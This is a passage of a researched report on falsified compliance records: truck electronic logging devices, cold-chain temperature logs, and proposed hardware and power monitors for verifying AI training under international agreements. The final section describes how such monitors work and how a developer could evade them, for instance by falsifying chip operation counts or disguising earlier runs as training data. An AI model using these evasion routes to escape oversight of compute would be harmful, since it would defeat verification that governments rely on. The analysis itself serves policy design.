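| The year before the mandate | None | 1,717 |
| About three months from December 2017 | Light | 1,912 |
| About five months from April 2018 | Full | 1,703 |

These totals can't show whether the recorders reduced crashes. The light-enforcement period was mostly winter and the full-enforcement period mostly spring and summer, while the baseline was a whole year. The government expected to prevent only 1,844 crashes a year, which is about 35 a week, or 2% of the earlier total if both figures count the same kinds of crash. Bad weather could easily hide a change of that size. The comparison by carrier size is better evidence, because large and small carriers drive in the same weather.

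Scott and colleagues explain their findings with offence displacement, a theory from criminology that people who can no longer break one rule unnoticed break another instead. Many truck drivers earn more when they cover more miles. Suppose a driver used to cover 600 miles in an illegal 12-hour day, at an average of 50 mph. To cover the same distance in 11 hours, the driver must average about 55 mph. The log now shows a legal day, but the driver has been going faster and is almost as tired. The ELD monitored the hours limit, which was only a stand-in for safety.

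Another possible explanation is that breaking the hours rules causes fewer crashes than regulators assumed. Some of the recorded improvement may also have been false, since inspectors count violations using the logs, and a well-falsified log shows none. But paper logs were easy to falsify too, so the real improvement may have been larger or smaller than the recorded one.

The speeding result is the most disputed. An industry analyst quoted in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* saw speeding violations fall, and credited the tracking systems that carriers often buy with their ELDs, which let managers see how fast their drivers were going. He did not dispute the crash findings. Both accounts could be true of different parts of the industry, because owner-operators, who drive their own trucks, have no manager to slow them down.

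The government could not confirm a safety benefit either, according to FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues*.

### Editing logs as a service

By 2025, sales agents were cold-calling carriers to offer "ELD editing", according to Overdrive's *ELD tampering* (2025). When the magazine called one company offering the service, a representative said it could add driving time after a driver had run out of hours. Industry sources also told Transport Topics that some vendors were conspiring with carriers to change logs without leaving a record.

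*FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs* (Lockridge, 2026) reports more specific allegations that FMCSA made in November 2026. Some providers allegedly let carriers call a support line to erase driving time and create fake rest periods while the truck was on the road. Others allegedly uploaded false logs during roadside inspections. Some logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 mph (about 210 km/h), which made the driving time look shorter. A 520-mile trip takes eight hours at 65 mph but only four at 130.

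Unlike in the European cases, the vendor carries out this fraud. An officer can find a driver's magnet, but if a vendor edits the log afterwards, there may be no evidence on the truck. Digital signatures like those on European tachograph data offer little protection if the company that controls the device is dishonest.

Inspectors can still check a log against facts outside it, as they did with paper charts. A log that shows a loaded truck travelling at 130 mph must be false, and a more careful forger would still have to make the log match fuel receipts and toll records.

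### Clearing the register

FMCSA said that self-certification had let noncompliant devices onto the register and had let vendors re-register devices it had already revoked, according to Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process*. In December 2025 the agency announced what it called a complete overhaul of its vetting. According to CDLLife (2025), it now checks each applicant's contact details and the device's technical specifications and pictures. It then compares the application with its lists of active, inactive, revoked and pending devices, and sorts applications by whether they meet the requirements.

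These checks should catch a vendor who resubmits a revoked device under a new name with the same pictures, but they are less likely to catch dishonest software. Lockridge (2025) points out in *FMCSA Cracks Down on Fraudulent ELDs With New Vetting System* that the overhaul did not include independent certification.

Wilkens (2026) reports in *The Hidden Problem Behind FMCSA's ELD Revocations* that researchers at the National Motor Freight Traffic Association, a trade body, found that dozens of registered ELDs may run on the same software platforms. If so, FMCSA could revoke one brand while others kept the same weakness, and a carrier that wanted to cheat could switch to one of those.

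FMCSA has also removed far more devices. CDLLife's *Truckers back to paper logs as FMCSA removes 12 ELDs* (2026) counts 79 revocations between January 2025 and 20 May 2026. In the largest removal so far, on 12 November 2026, the agency revoked 121 devices and providers withdrew another 12.

The removals are a poor measure of fraud. FMCSA usually says that a device failed to meet the minimum technical requirements, as it did when it removed four devices from the list, but a badly written, honest product can fail these too. The number of removals is also uncertain. Transport Topics reported 25 for 2025 when FMCSA announced the overhaul, while Bulk Transporter's *FMCSA overhauls flawed ELD vetting process* (2025) counted 62 new entries on the revoked list. A sudden rise may also reflect more effort by the regulator rather than more cheating, as with the Dutch tachograph offences.

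Revoking a device also hurts customers who did nothing wrong. Carriers have 60 days to replace it, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026), and their drivers may have to go back to paper logs in the meantime. After the deadline, inspectors can order drivers off the road if they still use the device. Vendors saved the cost of testing by certifying their own devices, but carriers who had trusted the register later bore some of that cost.

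The American Trucking Associations (ATA), which speaks mainly for trucking companies, and the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which speaks mainly for small operators, often represent different interests, but both supported the November removals (Guthrie, 2026, *ATA, OOIDA back FMCSA ELD removals*). Within a week, the ATA published a plan for independent certification, better fraud detection and closer oversight of providers (Lockridge, 2026, *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification*). The plan isn't a bad one just because the ATA's members have a commercial interest in stopping rivals who cheat.

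### The roadside campaign of 2026

The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA), an association of North American enforcement agencies and industry, made ELD tampering a focus of Roadcheck, its annual three-day inspection campaign. It issued new guidance to inspectors in March 2026. From 1 April, a false log that resulted from tampering was grounds for an out-of-service order, which bars a driver or vehicle from the road until the problem is fixed, according to Overdrive's *ELD tampering in crosshairs for CVSA's annual Roadcheck blitz* (2026).

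FleetOwner's *CVSA releases 2026 Roadcheck results highlighting vehicle and driver violations* (2026) reports 54,575 inspections across North America between 12 and 14 May. Inspectors were also looking for other problems, such as badly secured loads, so the total does not show how common tampering was.

CVSA had also announced the dates in February, so anyone with a false log had three months' notice to stay off the road. Transport Topics (2026) reported that some truckers parked for the week and that spot prices for refrigerated transport rose by 33.3%. Analysts attributed the rise to the inspections and the parked trucks. CVSA does run unannounced campaigns, including one on brakes that April.

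In December, CVSA published a study that combined the US inspections from Roadcheck with two years of carriers' crash and inspection records. Carriers cited for ELD tampering had an estimated crash rate 55.7% higher than other carriers (Lockridge, *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates*, 2026). Inspectors had put 7.31% of the cited carriers' drivers out of service, compared with 3.42% of other carriers' drivers (FleetOwner, *CVSA study links ELD tampering to higher crash rates and OOS violations*, 2026).

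CVSA warned that these were only associations. A carrier that falsifies logs may also neglect its brakes, and inspectors may find more tampering at carriers with bad crash records because they look harder there. The comparison group must also include some carriers whose tampering nobody noticed, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. Inspectors can still treat a tampering citation as a warning about the whole company.

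The ATA used the crash figure to argue for its certification plan before the study was published. But the study compared carriers with each other, not self-certified devices with independently certified ones.

### How much did self-certification matter?

The evidence is strongest that self-certification let bad devices onto the market and let some return after removal, because FMCSA ran the register and had little reason to exaggerate its own failure. The evidence that some vendors sold a service for falsifying driving-hours records is weaker, but it comes from several sources, including the regulator, people in the industry and a sales representative who described the service to a reporter. Revocation is an administrative decision, though, and the specific accusations of November 2026 remain unproven.

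Nobody has shown how much falsification resulted from self-certification. CDLLife's *Expect extra scrutiny on ELD tampering and load securement during Roadcheck 2026* (2026) reports that CVSA counted 58,382 violations for false driving records in 2025. But some false entries are mistakes by drivers who misunderstand the rules, and others involve no fault in the device, as when a driver logs work as rest.

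Independent certification would probably have kept out the crudest products. It would be less effective against a vendor who submits a compliant version for testing and later edits customers' logs. Catching that requires repeated checks on devices in use and on the vendor's records. Certification in Europe also did not stop drivers from using magnets or other people's cards.

Canada would make a fairer comparison than Europe because it requires third-party certification for the same kind of device (Wiseman 2025, *FMCSA to tighten ELD self-certification process*). Inspectors in both countries could check the logs of randomly chosen trucks against fuel and toll records to see whether the third-party-certified devices had fewer false entries.

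## How have cold-chain temperature records been falsified, and what exposed it?

In the clearest documented case, inspectors who arrived unannounced found that a Chinese drug company had forged the temperature records of refrigerated trucks. But most bad temperature records are weaker evidence of fraud than a false tachograph record, because poor thermometers, broken alarms and careless staff can produce the same errors. Buyers and shippers can also put their own recorder in with the goods, an option traffic police lack.

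### Who gains from a false record

A carrier can save fuel by running the refrigeration less, but the fuel saved is worth very little compared with a trailer full of fish. If a trailer's cooling unit burns about three litres of diesel an hour, switching it off for a two-day trip saves around 140 litres.

Carriers have a stronger motive to falsify temperature records after something has gone wrong. A carrier whose refrigeration failed overnight can admit it and perhaps pay for the load, or produce a normal-looking record and hope the customer notices nothing. It may not have considered falsifying a record until the morning after the breakdown, whereas operators often planned tachograph fraud in advance as a routine way to save money.

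Clinics and wholesalers face a similar choice when a refrigerator fails. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Vaccines for Children Program* (2012), a US government review, found that 34 clinics and other providers had let vaccines get too warm or too cold. On the day inspectors visited, they held vaccines worth about $369,000 in total, or nearly $11,000 per provider. The government had supplied these vaccines free, so providers that reported a problem would not have lost the purchase price. But they would have had to call the manufacturer and perhaps discard the stock, and the programme could suspend providers that failed to correct their mistakes.

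Patients harmed by a weakened vaccine can't easily detect the problem. The vaccine usually looks normal, and a child who catches measles after vaccination may be one of the few whom even a good vaccine fails to protect.

### What the rules require

In the EU, frozen food must normally stay at −18°C or colder. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 37/2005* (2005) requires the trucks and warehouses that handle it to have recorders that measure the air temperature at frequent, regular intervals. The recorders must meet the European standard EN 12830, and the food company must keep the dated records for at least a year. Shop display cabinets and local deliveries need only a visible thermometer.

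The regulation has no equivalent of the tachograph's approved workshops, numbered seals or personal cards. The company under inspection chooses the recorder, holds it and stores its data. The recorder also measures the temperature of the air rather than the food, and air cools again much faster than a pallet of fish that has begun to thaw.

The EU's guidelines on good distribution practice for medicines make the supplying wholesaler responsible for keeping them within their temperature limits in transit. Anyone who transports the medicines must report a breach to the wholesaler and the customer, and the customer may ask for evidence that they stayed within the limits. British inspectors also checked wholesalers against these guidelines (Brown, Madigan and Ault, 2017, *MHRA GDP Inspection Deficiency Data 2016*).

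The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 sanitary transport rule leaves more to the contract between shipper and carrier. The shipper specifies the temperature in writing. A carrier that has accepted responsibility for it must, if the shipper or receiver asks, show that it kept to that temperature. The shipper and carrier can agree on any method of showing this, including readings taken only at loading and unloading. Such readings could miss a mid-trip failure if the trailer had time to cool down again.

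### Vaccines that left the cold chain

Temperature recorders are of little use when goods bypass them, as China's best-known cold-chain scandal shows. In March 2016 Chinese authorities announced arrests over an illegal vaccine trade centred on Shandong province. According to Citeline's *China Vaccine Scandal*, a mother and daughter there had supplied vaccines to many provinces for years. The vaccines were genuine, but the sellers had not stored them properly.

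Fortune's *The Weak Regulators Behind China's Vaccine Scandal* (2016) reports 130 arrests in the first weeks. The authorities said 29 companies had run illegal drug businesses and 16 institutions had given patients the vaccines. Citeline later reported more than 200 arrests and 357 officials punished.

Neither account describes forged temperature logs. People who trade outside the licensed system don't have to defeat its recorders. The 16 institutions are more worrying, because buyers are supposed to check how vaccines were stored. A clinic that buys from an unlicensed dealer without asking about storage is unlikely to put a temperature logger in the box.

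The regulator's proposed reforms dealt mainly with the vaccine trade. According to RAPS's *Asia Regulatory Roundup*, they would have routed all vaccine sales through regional centres, made each dose traceable from factory to patient, and increased temperature recording.

### Asking companies, then surprising them

In May 2016 the Chinese regulator ordered all drug wholesalers to inspect themselves for ten kinds of illegal conduct, such as buying from unlicensed sellers and inventing the source of a consignment. They had to describe the methods used and name the people involved. RWTH Aachen's *The result of the most critical self-inspection* (2016), a repost of a Chinese newspaper report, states that 12,480 wholesalers sent in a report, 370 did not, and 75 applied to give up their licences. The regulator complained that some companies had played down serious problems to try to get through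 the inspection.

Surprise inspections of 50 wholesalers in the same year found serious defects at 38. The inspectors did not choose companies at random, so this rate may not hold for Chinese wholesalers in general. But it suggests that many of the self-inspection reports understated the companies' problems.

RWTH Aachen's *Flight inspection* (2016) reports that in Hunan province, not even the leader of the inspection team knew which company it would visit until the team reached its destination and opened a sealed envelope together. Five wholesalers lost their certificates in the first round. Officials listed badly run systems for controlling warehouse temperature among the problems, but did not accuse those companies of forging temperature readings.

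CFDI's *2017年度药品检查报告* (2018), the annual report of the Chinese drug regulator's inspection centre, describes a surprise inspection in 2017 of Hangzhou Puji, which made a biological product from pig blood. The inspection exposed forged temperature records for the refrigerated trucks that carried the blood. The company had also forged temperature readings from a room used in sterility checks, invented results for finished and unfinished products, and changed the clock on a laboratory computer.

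CFDI does not explain how the inspectors could tell that the truck records were forged. The company had falsified so much that one discrepancy may have led them to the rest. Somebody who forged a single truck's log after a breakdown would be much harder to catch.

Inspectors visited 38 makers of traditional medicines without warning in 2017, choosing 16 because product tests had raised doubts and 12 because of complaints or tip-offs. Some drug makers kept two or even three sets of books, one of them for inspectors. A company needs to know what it really bought and used, so it keeps a genuine set somewhere on the premises. But it doesn't need a genuine temperature record to run the business once the goods have arrived, so a surprise visit may find nothing that contradicts a forged one.

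### Neglect looks much the same

CFDI's inspectors also checked 15 wholesalers that handled biological products or refrigerated medicines. One had suspended business and six failed. The common problems were unsuitable refrigeration equipment, untrained staff, gaps in temperature records, cold stores that gave no alarm when they got too warm, and deliveries with no temperature record at all.

These look like neglect, and CFDI does not describe them as forgery. But a gap in a record looks the same whether a battery died or somebody deleted a night of out-of-range readings. Inspectors can punish a company for the gap without establishing its cause, which reduces the incentive to delete data.

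Companies can also falsify the evidence that a monitoring system works. Global Key Solutions' *China NMPA Inspection* (2018), a commercial summary of a Chinese regulator's notice, describes a surprise inspection of a drug wholesaler in Inner Mongolia. The report the wholesaler had submitted on tests of its temperature and humidity monitoring contained falsified information. This resembles a false tachograph calibration, although nothing in the summary suggests that the temperature readings themselves were wrong.

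Some offenders do not falsify temperature records at all. 淮南市市场监督管理局's *行政处罚决定书* (2024), a penalty decision by the market regulator in the Chinese city of Huainan, concerns a pharmacy that kept probiotics labelled for storage at 2–8°C in a household refrigerator. The thermometer inside, which was apparently working, read 19°C, and anyone who opened the door could have seen it.

### Two thermometers side by side

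The 2012 American review is the most useful test of ordinary temperature records, because its inspectors measured the temperature themselves. The Vaccines for Children programme supplied free vaccines through about 44,000 providers, mostly private practices. In the spring of 2011, inspectors visited 45 of them in the five states and cities that ordered the most vaccine.

At each site, they put a calibrated logger in a refrigerator and another in a freezer, next to the probe of the provider's own thermometer. Each logger took a reading every 15 minutes for two weeks, more than 1,300 in all. The providers kept writing down temperatures themselves, normally twice a day, and posted their logs to the inspectors afterwards.

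All 45 providers wrote down at least one temperature that differed from the logger's. The average difference was about 2°F (1°C) in refrigerators and 4°F (2°C) in freezers. Small differences mean little, since the loggers could be off by 1 or 2°F. But about half the providers were wrong by at least 5°F at some point. One provider wrote down 40°F (4°C), a good temperature for vaccines, for a refrigerator where the logger beside the probe measured 23°F (−5°C).

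The logs from the year before look too good as well:

| Source | Share of readings outside the permitted range |
|---|---|
| Inspectors' loggers in freezers, two weeks in 2011 | 17% |
| Inspectors' loggers in refrigerators, two weeks in 2011 | 13% |
| Logs of the 12 providers that recorded any breach in 2010 | 0.6% |
| Logs of the other providers in 2010 | None |

Part of this gap has an innocent explanation, because staff took their readings during working hours, while the loggers also ran at night and at weekends. Many of the breaches were also tiny. Excluding readings within 1°F of the permitted range lowers the loggers' figures to 11% for freezers and 8% for refrigerators, which is still more than ten times the rate in the providers' logs.

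The HHS Office of Inspector General concluded only that the thermometers were inaccurate or that staff had recorded the temperatures inaccurately, which leaves open whether anyone invented readings. Thermometer error is plausible because 38 of the 45 providers had at least one thermometer without proof of proper calibration. The circumstances also count against deliberate deception. The providers had two weeks' notice of the visit and knew that the inspectors' loggers were there, so anyone trying to deceive the inspectors had good reason to fix the refrigerator first, or at least to write down a believable number.

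Besides deceit and a faulty thermometer, a third possible explanation is habit. Someone who has written 40°F every morning for a year may write it again without looking. The reading is invented, but the person may sincerely believe that the refrigerator is fine. The review cannot distinguish this from a faulty thermometer, because inspectors compared the logger's readings with what staff wrote down, not with what the thermometer displayed. A photograph of the display at each reading would have distinguished the two.

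In the review, vaccines at 34 of the 45 providers (76%) spent at least five hours of the two weeks outside the permitted temperature range. Some news reports misread this as 76% of all vaccine, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which ran the programme, publicly corrected them, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *(VCF) Vaccines for Children Program* (2012). CIDRAP News' *CDC* (2012) reported that the CDC thought the problem was probably not widespread. The inspectors had chosen the 45 providers for variety rather than at random, so nobody can calculate a national rate from the results.

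Ordinary inspections had missed much of this. State and city health departments had visited 25 of the 45 providers in the previous year and found an average of two unmet requirements at each. The federal inspectors found an average of six. Some providers' compliance may have worsened between the inspections, but two were using small dormitory-style refrigerators, which the programme banned for permanent storage. The earlier inspectors had not reported these refrigerators, though they had visited one of the two providers less than two months before the federal inspection.

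Neither the American review nor CFDI's report counts how often people falsified temperatures on purpose. The British survey of tachograph convictions in 1998 at least sorted offenders by method, but with temperature records it is hard even to show that there was an offender.

### The customer's own logger

A company that ships strawberries or insulin can put its own temperature logger in with the goods, whereas a police force cannot fit its own tachograph to every truck. Vass (2002), writing in *Logistics* when container fraud was rising, argued that small portable loggers could be crucial for finding gaps in the cold chain and defeating fraud.

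The shipper starts the logger at loading and places it among the goods. It takes a reading every few minutes, and the receiver downloads the data on arrival. Some models also send readings over the mobile phone network during the trip, so the shipper can call the driver while there is still time to save the load. Goods by the doors may be several degrees warmer than goods in the middle, so the logger's position affects its readings, and large loads often need more than one logger.

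The carrier usually has its own record from the refrigeration unit, so to hide a breakdown it must falsify that record and also defeat a logger that belongs to someone else. The EU sought the same advantage when it required tachographs to compare the motion sensor's data with a second source.

Loggers also go missing. A warehouse worker may have thrown one out with the packaging, or a carrier may have removed it to hide a temperature failure, and the loss alone doesn't show which. Putting two loggers in different places makes it less likely that all the data will be lost by accident, and a logger that transmits during the trip leaves a record up to the moment it stopped. The contract should settle in advance what happens if data are missing, since the shipper and carrier are unlikely to agree afterwards.

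The law of carriage often puts the burden of proof on the carrier. In the United States, a cargo owner generally must show that the goods were in good condition when the carrier took them and damaged when they arrived. The carrier must then prove that it was not negligent and that the damage came from one of a few accepted causes, such as the goods' natural tendency to spoil. In *Missouri Pacific Railroad v. Elmore & Stahl* (1964), a jury had found that the railway was not negligent in carrying a shipment of melons that spoiled. The Supreme Court still held the railway liable, because it had not proved that the melons' natural tendency to spoil was the only cause.

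The CMR convention, which covers most international road freight in Europe, has a similar rule. A carrier with a refrigerated truck can blame the nature of the goods only if it proves that it chose, maintained and used the equipment properly and followed the instructions it was given.

A carrier with no temperature record is therefore in a weak position, unlike the Italian hauliers who could get a lower fine by claiming to have no tachograph records. The burden of proof discourages carriers from losing data, but it also makes a convincing false record more valuable, so the customer's logger is needed to discourage fabrication.

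Customers also have a stake in what the temperature records show. A shipper who loaded the goods warm would like to blame the carrier, and a buyer may use a small breach as an excuse to reject a load because the market price has fallen. Carriers usually protect themselves by measuring the goods' temperature at loading and noting it on the transport documents. If the parties still disagree, an independent surveyor can examine the goods and compare all the records.

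### A label that darkens with heat

The vaccine vial monitor attaches the sensor to the goods themselves. It is a small label on the vial with a dark ring around a lighter square. Heat causes an irreversible chemical reaction that darkens the square. When the square is as dark as the ring, health workers must throw the vial away. The label needs no battery, no download and almost no training, and the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF have used it on oral polio vaccine since 1996.

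The reaction runs faster at higher temperatures, so the label adds up heat over the vial's whole life. Vaccines differ in how much heat they can stand, and the WHO specifies several grades of monitor, named after the number of days they last at 37°C. These were the first four:

| Grade | Time to discard point at 37°C | At 25°C | At 5°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| VVM2 | 2 days | Not specified | 225 days |
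| VVM7 | 7 days | 45 days | More than 2 years |
| VVM14 | 14 days | 90 days | More than 3 years |
| VVM30 | 30 days | 193 days | More than 4 years |

The square on a VVM14 label reaches the discard point after 14 days at 37°C or 90 days at 25°C, and partial exposures add up. Seven days at 37°C use half the label's life, and a further 45 days at 25°C use the other half.

In a field trial during a 2009 polio campaign in Mali, Halm and colleagues had vaccinators carry oral polio vaccine without ice packs in temperatures of up to about 40°C. No vial's heat-sensitive label reached its discard point. The vaccinators used the vaccine quickly enough that it did not need constant cooling, and only the labels could have shown them that this was safe.

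The vial monitor has serious limits. It measures heat exposure rather than the vaccine's strength, so its reliability depends on how well its grade matches the vaccine. It also cannot show when the exposure happened. If a vial passes through a factory, an airline, a national store and three trucks, a dark square proves that somebody let it get warm but not who. Staff would have to check the labels at each handover to identify who was responsible.

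Most importantly, a vial monitor does not show freezing, which ruins several common vaccines, including those against hepatitis B and tetanus. In the American review, 19 of the 45 providers had refrigerators that were too cold for at least five hours, and only four had refrigerators that were too warm. At eight providers, the refrigerator fell to freezing point or below. Vial monitors would have missed all of the cold refrigerators, so health services need separate freeze indicators.

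### Does it matter who owns the sensor?

It matters a good deal, but mainly because of what the owner stands to lose.

| Who controls the sensor | Possible reason to misreport | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier | To avoid paying for a spoiled load | The customer has to trust the carrier's record |
| Shipper | To hide that the goods were warm at loading | The carrier has the logger during the trip |
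| Buyer | To reject a load that it no longer wants | The carrier has the logger during the trip |
| Clinic or warehouse | To avoid waste, extra work or suspension | Nobody else may be measuring |
| Inspector | Little | It covers only the weeks of the test |

A second sensor makes cheating harder but not impossible. The carrier still has the shipper's logger in its trailer for days and could in principle falsify what it measures, as truck drivers did by using magnets on motion sensors. Vial monitors are harder to falsify this way because a cheat would have to tamper with thousands of labels instead of one device.

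Giving the buyer a temperature sensor is useful only if the buyer wants to know whether the goods stayed cold, and that depends on whether the buyer loses anything if they didn't. A supermarket that receives thawed fish will lose money and customers, so it has good reason to read its logger. A clinic that receives a weakened vaccine may lose nothing, because neither its staff nor the patient can tell. The Shandong buyers were in the clinic's position.

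For vaccines, it makes more sense for whoever pays for the programme to own the second sensor. The American inspectors needed only 86 loggers to test 45 providers. Since 2011, health departments had already been required to visit half of their providers every year, or about 22,000 nationwide. If they left two loggers behind on a random tenth of these visits, they would test about 2,200 providers a year, and would need only about 150 pairs if each pair could be used 15 times a year.

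## What monitors have been proposed for AI training?

Researchers have proposed monitors for almost every point where a training run leaves a trace: inside the AI chip, beside it, on its power supply and on the network cables that leave the building. The designs that a treaty would need most exist only as written proposals or laboratory prototypes. Researchers also disagree about whether a monitor should only reveal tampering or stop the chip from working.

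*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) requires the Verifier to confirm both that the Prover's declared work happened as described and that no other large-scale work took place, in known or hidden data centres. A monitor attached to a known chip cannot find undeclared compute elsewhere, so the designs below all assume that somebody has already located the chips.

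Several of the proposed monitors send the Verifier a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the data, instead of the data. Any change to the data changes the hash, and nobody can practically recover the data from the hash.

| Design | What it measures | Where | Who holds the keys | What reaches the Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance counters | Operations, memory use, power | On the chip | The chip, if it signs its counts | Counts |
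| Attestation | Which software the chip loaded | On the chip | The chip, with a key from the factory | A signed report |
| Licence blocks | Use of a fixed allowance | Across the chip | The licensing authority | Requests for new licences |
| FlexHEG | Data entering and leaving the chip | Beside the chip, in an enclosure | The guarantee processor; several governments could control updates | A signed certificate |
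| Power sensors | Electric current or energy | On the supply | Nobody | Readings |
| Cluster fingerprinting | All network traffic in and out | At the edge of the data centre | No shared key | Hashes |
| MIRI's low-trust system | Network traffic, plus a re-run sample of the work | Around groups of servers | Each side trusts only its own computers | Hashes and a verdict |

### Counters and signed reports

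NVIDIA's H100, a common AI chip, already counts its arithmetic operations, memory accesses and network traffic. Ansari considers these counters the cheapest way to meter compute, since the hardware exists, but also the weakest against a determined cheat. Engineers designed them for debugging, and firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip, can access them.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip that generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and shares the public one before measurement begins. The chip signs each count with its private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the count came from that chip and that nobody has changed it since. The signature does not show that the original count was right.

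Attestation applies the same idea to software. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into each H100. When the chip starts, secure boot checks that its firmware carries a valid signature. The chip can then sign a report on its state, which the Verifier can check if it trusts the manufacturer.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were using such features to record how a developer trained a model. In EQTY's version, the hardware keys sign a record of the software present at the start and of the code and data the developer loaded later. An auditor with the full logs can confirm that this software ran. But the developer can also run other software that keeps no record, so the method can support a claim about one job but can't rule out other jobs.

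Scale is another limit. NVIDIA's early version worked only within a single server in 2025, and Ansari still considered this the main obstacle in 2026. NVIDIA also designed these features to protect cloud customers from each other and from the cloud company. They do not protect the chip from physical attack by its owner, who would be the suspect under a treaty.

### Chips that need a licence

James Petrie has proposed two ways to make a chip stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing its licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes doing this with new firmware. Existing chips might support it within a year, because it needs only fairly common security features that the H100 appears to have.

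*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more secure version, with thousands of small security blocks built into each chip. Each block has a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works. To renew it, the block generates a random number, and the licensing authority signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key wired permanently into the chip. Because the number is new each time, old licences cannot be reused. If the allowance runs out, the block disrupts a piece of essential logic and the chip stops working properly.

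Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 would be enough with protection against physical attacks, which takes up a lot of space in smartcards and payment terminals. Nobody had made the blocks or tested them against such attacks when Ansari reviewed the design in April 2026.

The authority would learn from the blocks how much allowance a chip had requested, but little about what the chip did with it. The blocks are better suited to enforcing a limit than to checking a claim.

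### A guarantee processor beside the chip

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It combines a guarantee processor, which monitors what the AI chip does and checks it against agreed rules, with a secure enclosure that protects both the processor and the chip from tampering.

Petrie and Aarne favour putting the guarantee processor on the only path by which data and instructions enter or leave the chip. There it could inspect everything that passes and encrypt outgoing traffic so that only approved chips could read it. Engineers could add it to existing machines by building it into a replacement network card. The Verifier would receive a signed certificate that the chip had followed the rule, without seeing the model or the data.

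The guarantee processor relies on the developer's software to declare each operation the chip performs, such as a multiplication of two tables of numbers. It then recalculates a random part of the result. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be fast enough to keep up with one of the 192 processing units on NVIDIA's Blackwell chip. One chip's declarations take up only about 10 kilobytes a second, but a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte a second, too much for every chip to keep a full copy.

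The rules will need updating. Under FlexHEG, a device would accept new rules only if enough members of a named group, perhaps governments, had signed them. A small adjustment might need a simple majority, while a complete replacement might need a larger one. Anyone could study the design, and inspectors could scan randomly chosen processors to check that they matched it.

The prototype built so far uses high-resolution power measurements and is much simpler than the full design. Petrie and Aarne estimated that a $10 million to $100 million programme could produce a working version, and that deployment could follow within two to four years if it was easy to integrate. Their figures imply that if the hardware were built into new chips, it would be 3.7 to 7.9 years before those chips displaced the older ones.

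The enclosure creates practical problems too. A modern AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which the enclosure has to let out without letting an intruder in. Chips also break down, and a cheat could use repairs as an excuse for opening the enclosure.

### Counting operations across several chips

The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so a limit on the run's total compute requires a count that covers all of them. Adding up each chip's total is not enough, because a developer could say that 80% of a data centre was answering users' questions and 20% was training a model when all of it was training the same model.

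FlexHEG would instead attach the count to the data. Each chip first switches off and on again, which erases its memory, then starts a log with its own count at zero. Whenever it sends data to another chip, it also sends its whole log. The receiving chip adds any chips missing from its own log and keeps the higher count for any chip that appears in both.

Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B. B performs 1,000 and sends its result back. A performs another 500 and sends the new result to chip C, which has already done 700 of its own:

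| Step | Log after the step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A calculates | On A: A 2,000 | 2,000 |
| B receives A's result and calculates | On B: A 2,000, B 1,000 | 3,000 |
| A receives B's result | On A: A 2,000, B 1,000 | 3,000 |
| A calculates again | On A: A 2,500, B 1,000 | 3,500 |
| C receives A's result | On C: A 2,500, B 1,000, C 700 | 4,200 |

The three chips performed 4,200 operations in all, which matches C's log. If the chips had passed on only a running total, A would have added B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 in the third step and counted its first 2,000 operations twice. A log with separate entries for a million chips would be about 30 megabytes, far less than the gigabytes of data that the chips typically exchange.

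A cheat could still bring in the results of an earlier run disguised as ordinary training data, so that the count started again from zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor should inspect incoming data and record its hash, or that the system should hold unexplained data back for a few months. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a three-month delay, a developer who wanted to reach 10²⁷ would need ten runs with nine waits between them, or at least 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne count ten restarts and arrive at 30.)

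This arithmetic depends on each chip counting its own operations correctly. Petrie and Aarne assume it can do this using performance counters, the instructions sent to the chip, or its power use. If someone falsifies that count, every log that includes it will be wrong.

### Cloud records and power

Some monitoring could use information that companies already collect. Cloud providers record how many chips each customer used, what kind and for how long, for billing. A regulator could ask for these records today. But these records do not cover companies that own their chips, and in a dispute between two countries the provider might side with its own government.

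Electricity meters can also reveal a large cluster. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. But a climate simulation on similar machines could use as much. Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use.

Software that combines power use with other signs, such as network traffic and how busy the chips are, does better. Researchers have trained classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody in these tests was trying to disguise the work. Even then, 95% may not be enough. Suppose that ten jobs out of 1,000 are secret training and that the classifier is right 95% of the time about both secret and innocent jobs. It will flag nine or ten of the secret jobs and about 50 innocent ones.

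In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expected that classifying work by its power use would be difficult if a state was trying to hide it. They thought it might be feasible if the Verifier had temporary access to the code and could learn what each declared job looked like.

The newest prototype, described in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), takes a similar approach. A sensor outside the chip recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by a GPU, the most common type of AI chip. A model learned what permitted work looked like, in this case idling and inference (running a finished AI model), and flagged anything that looked different. It caught at least 99.9% of the short stretches of prohibited training, including training hidden in five ways, although it had been given no examples of training.

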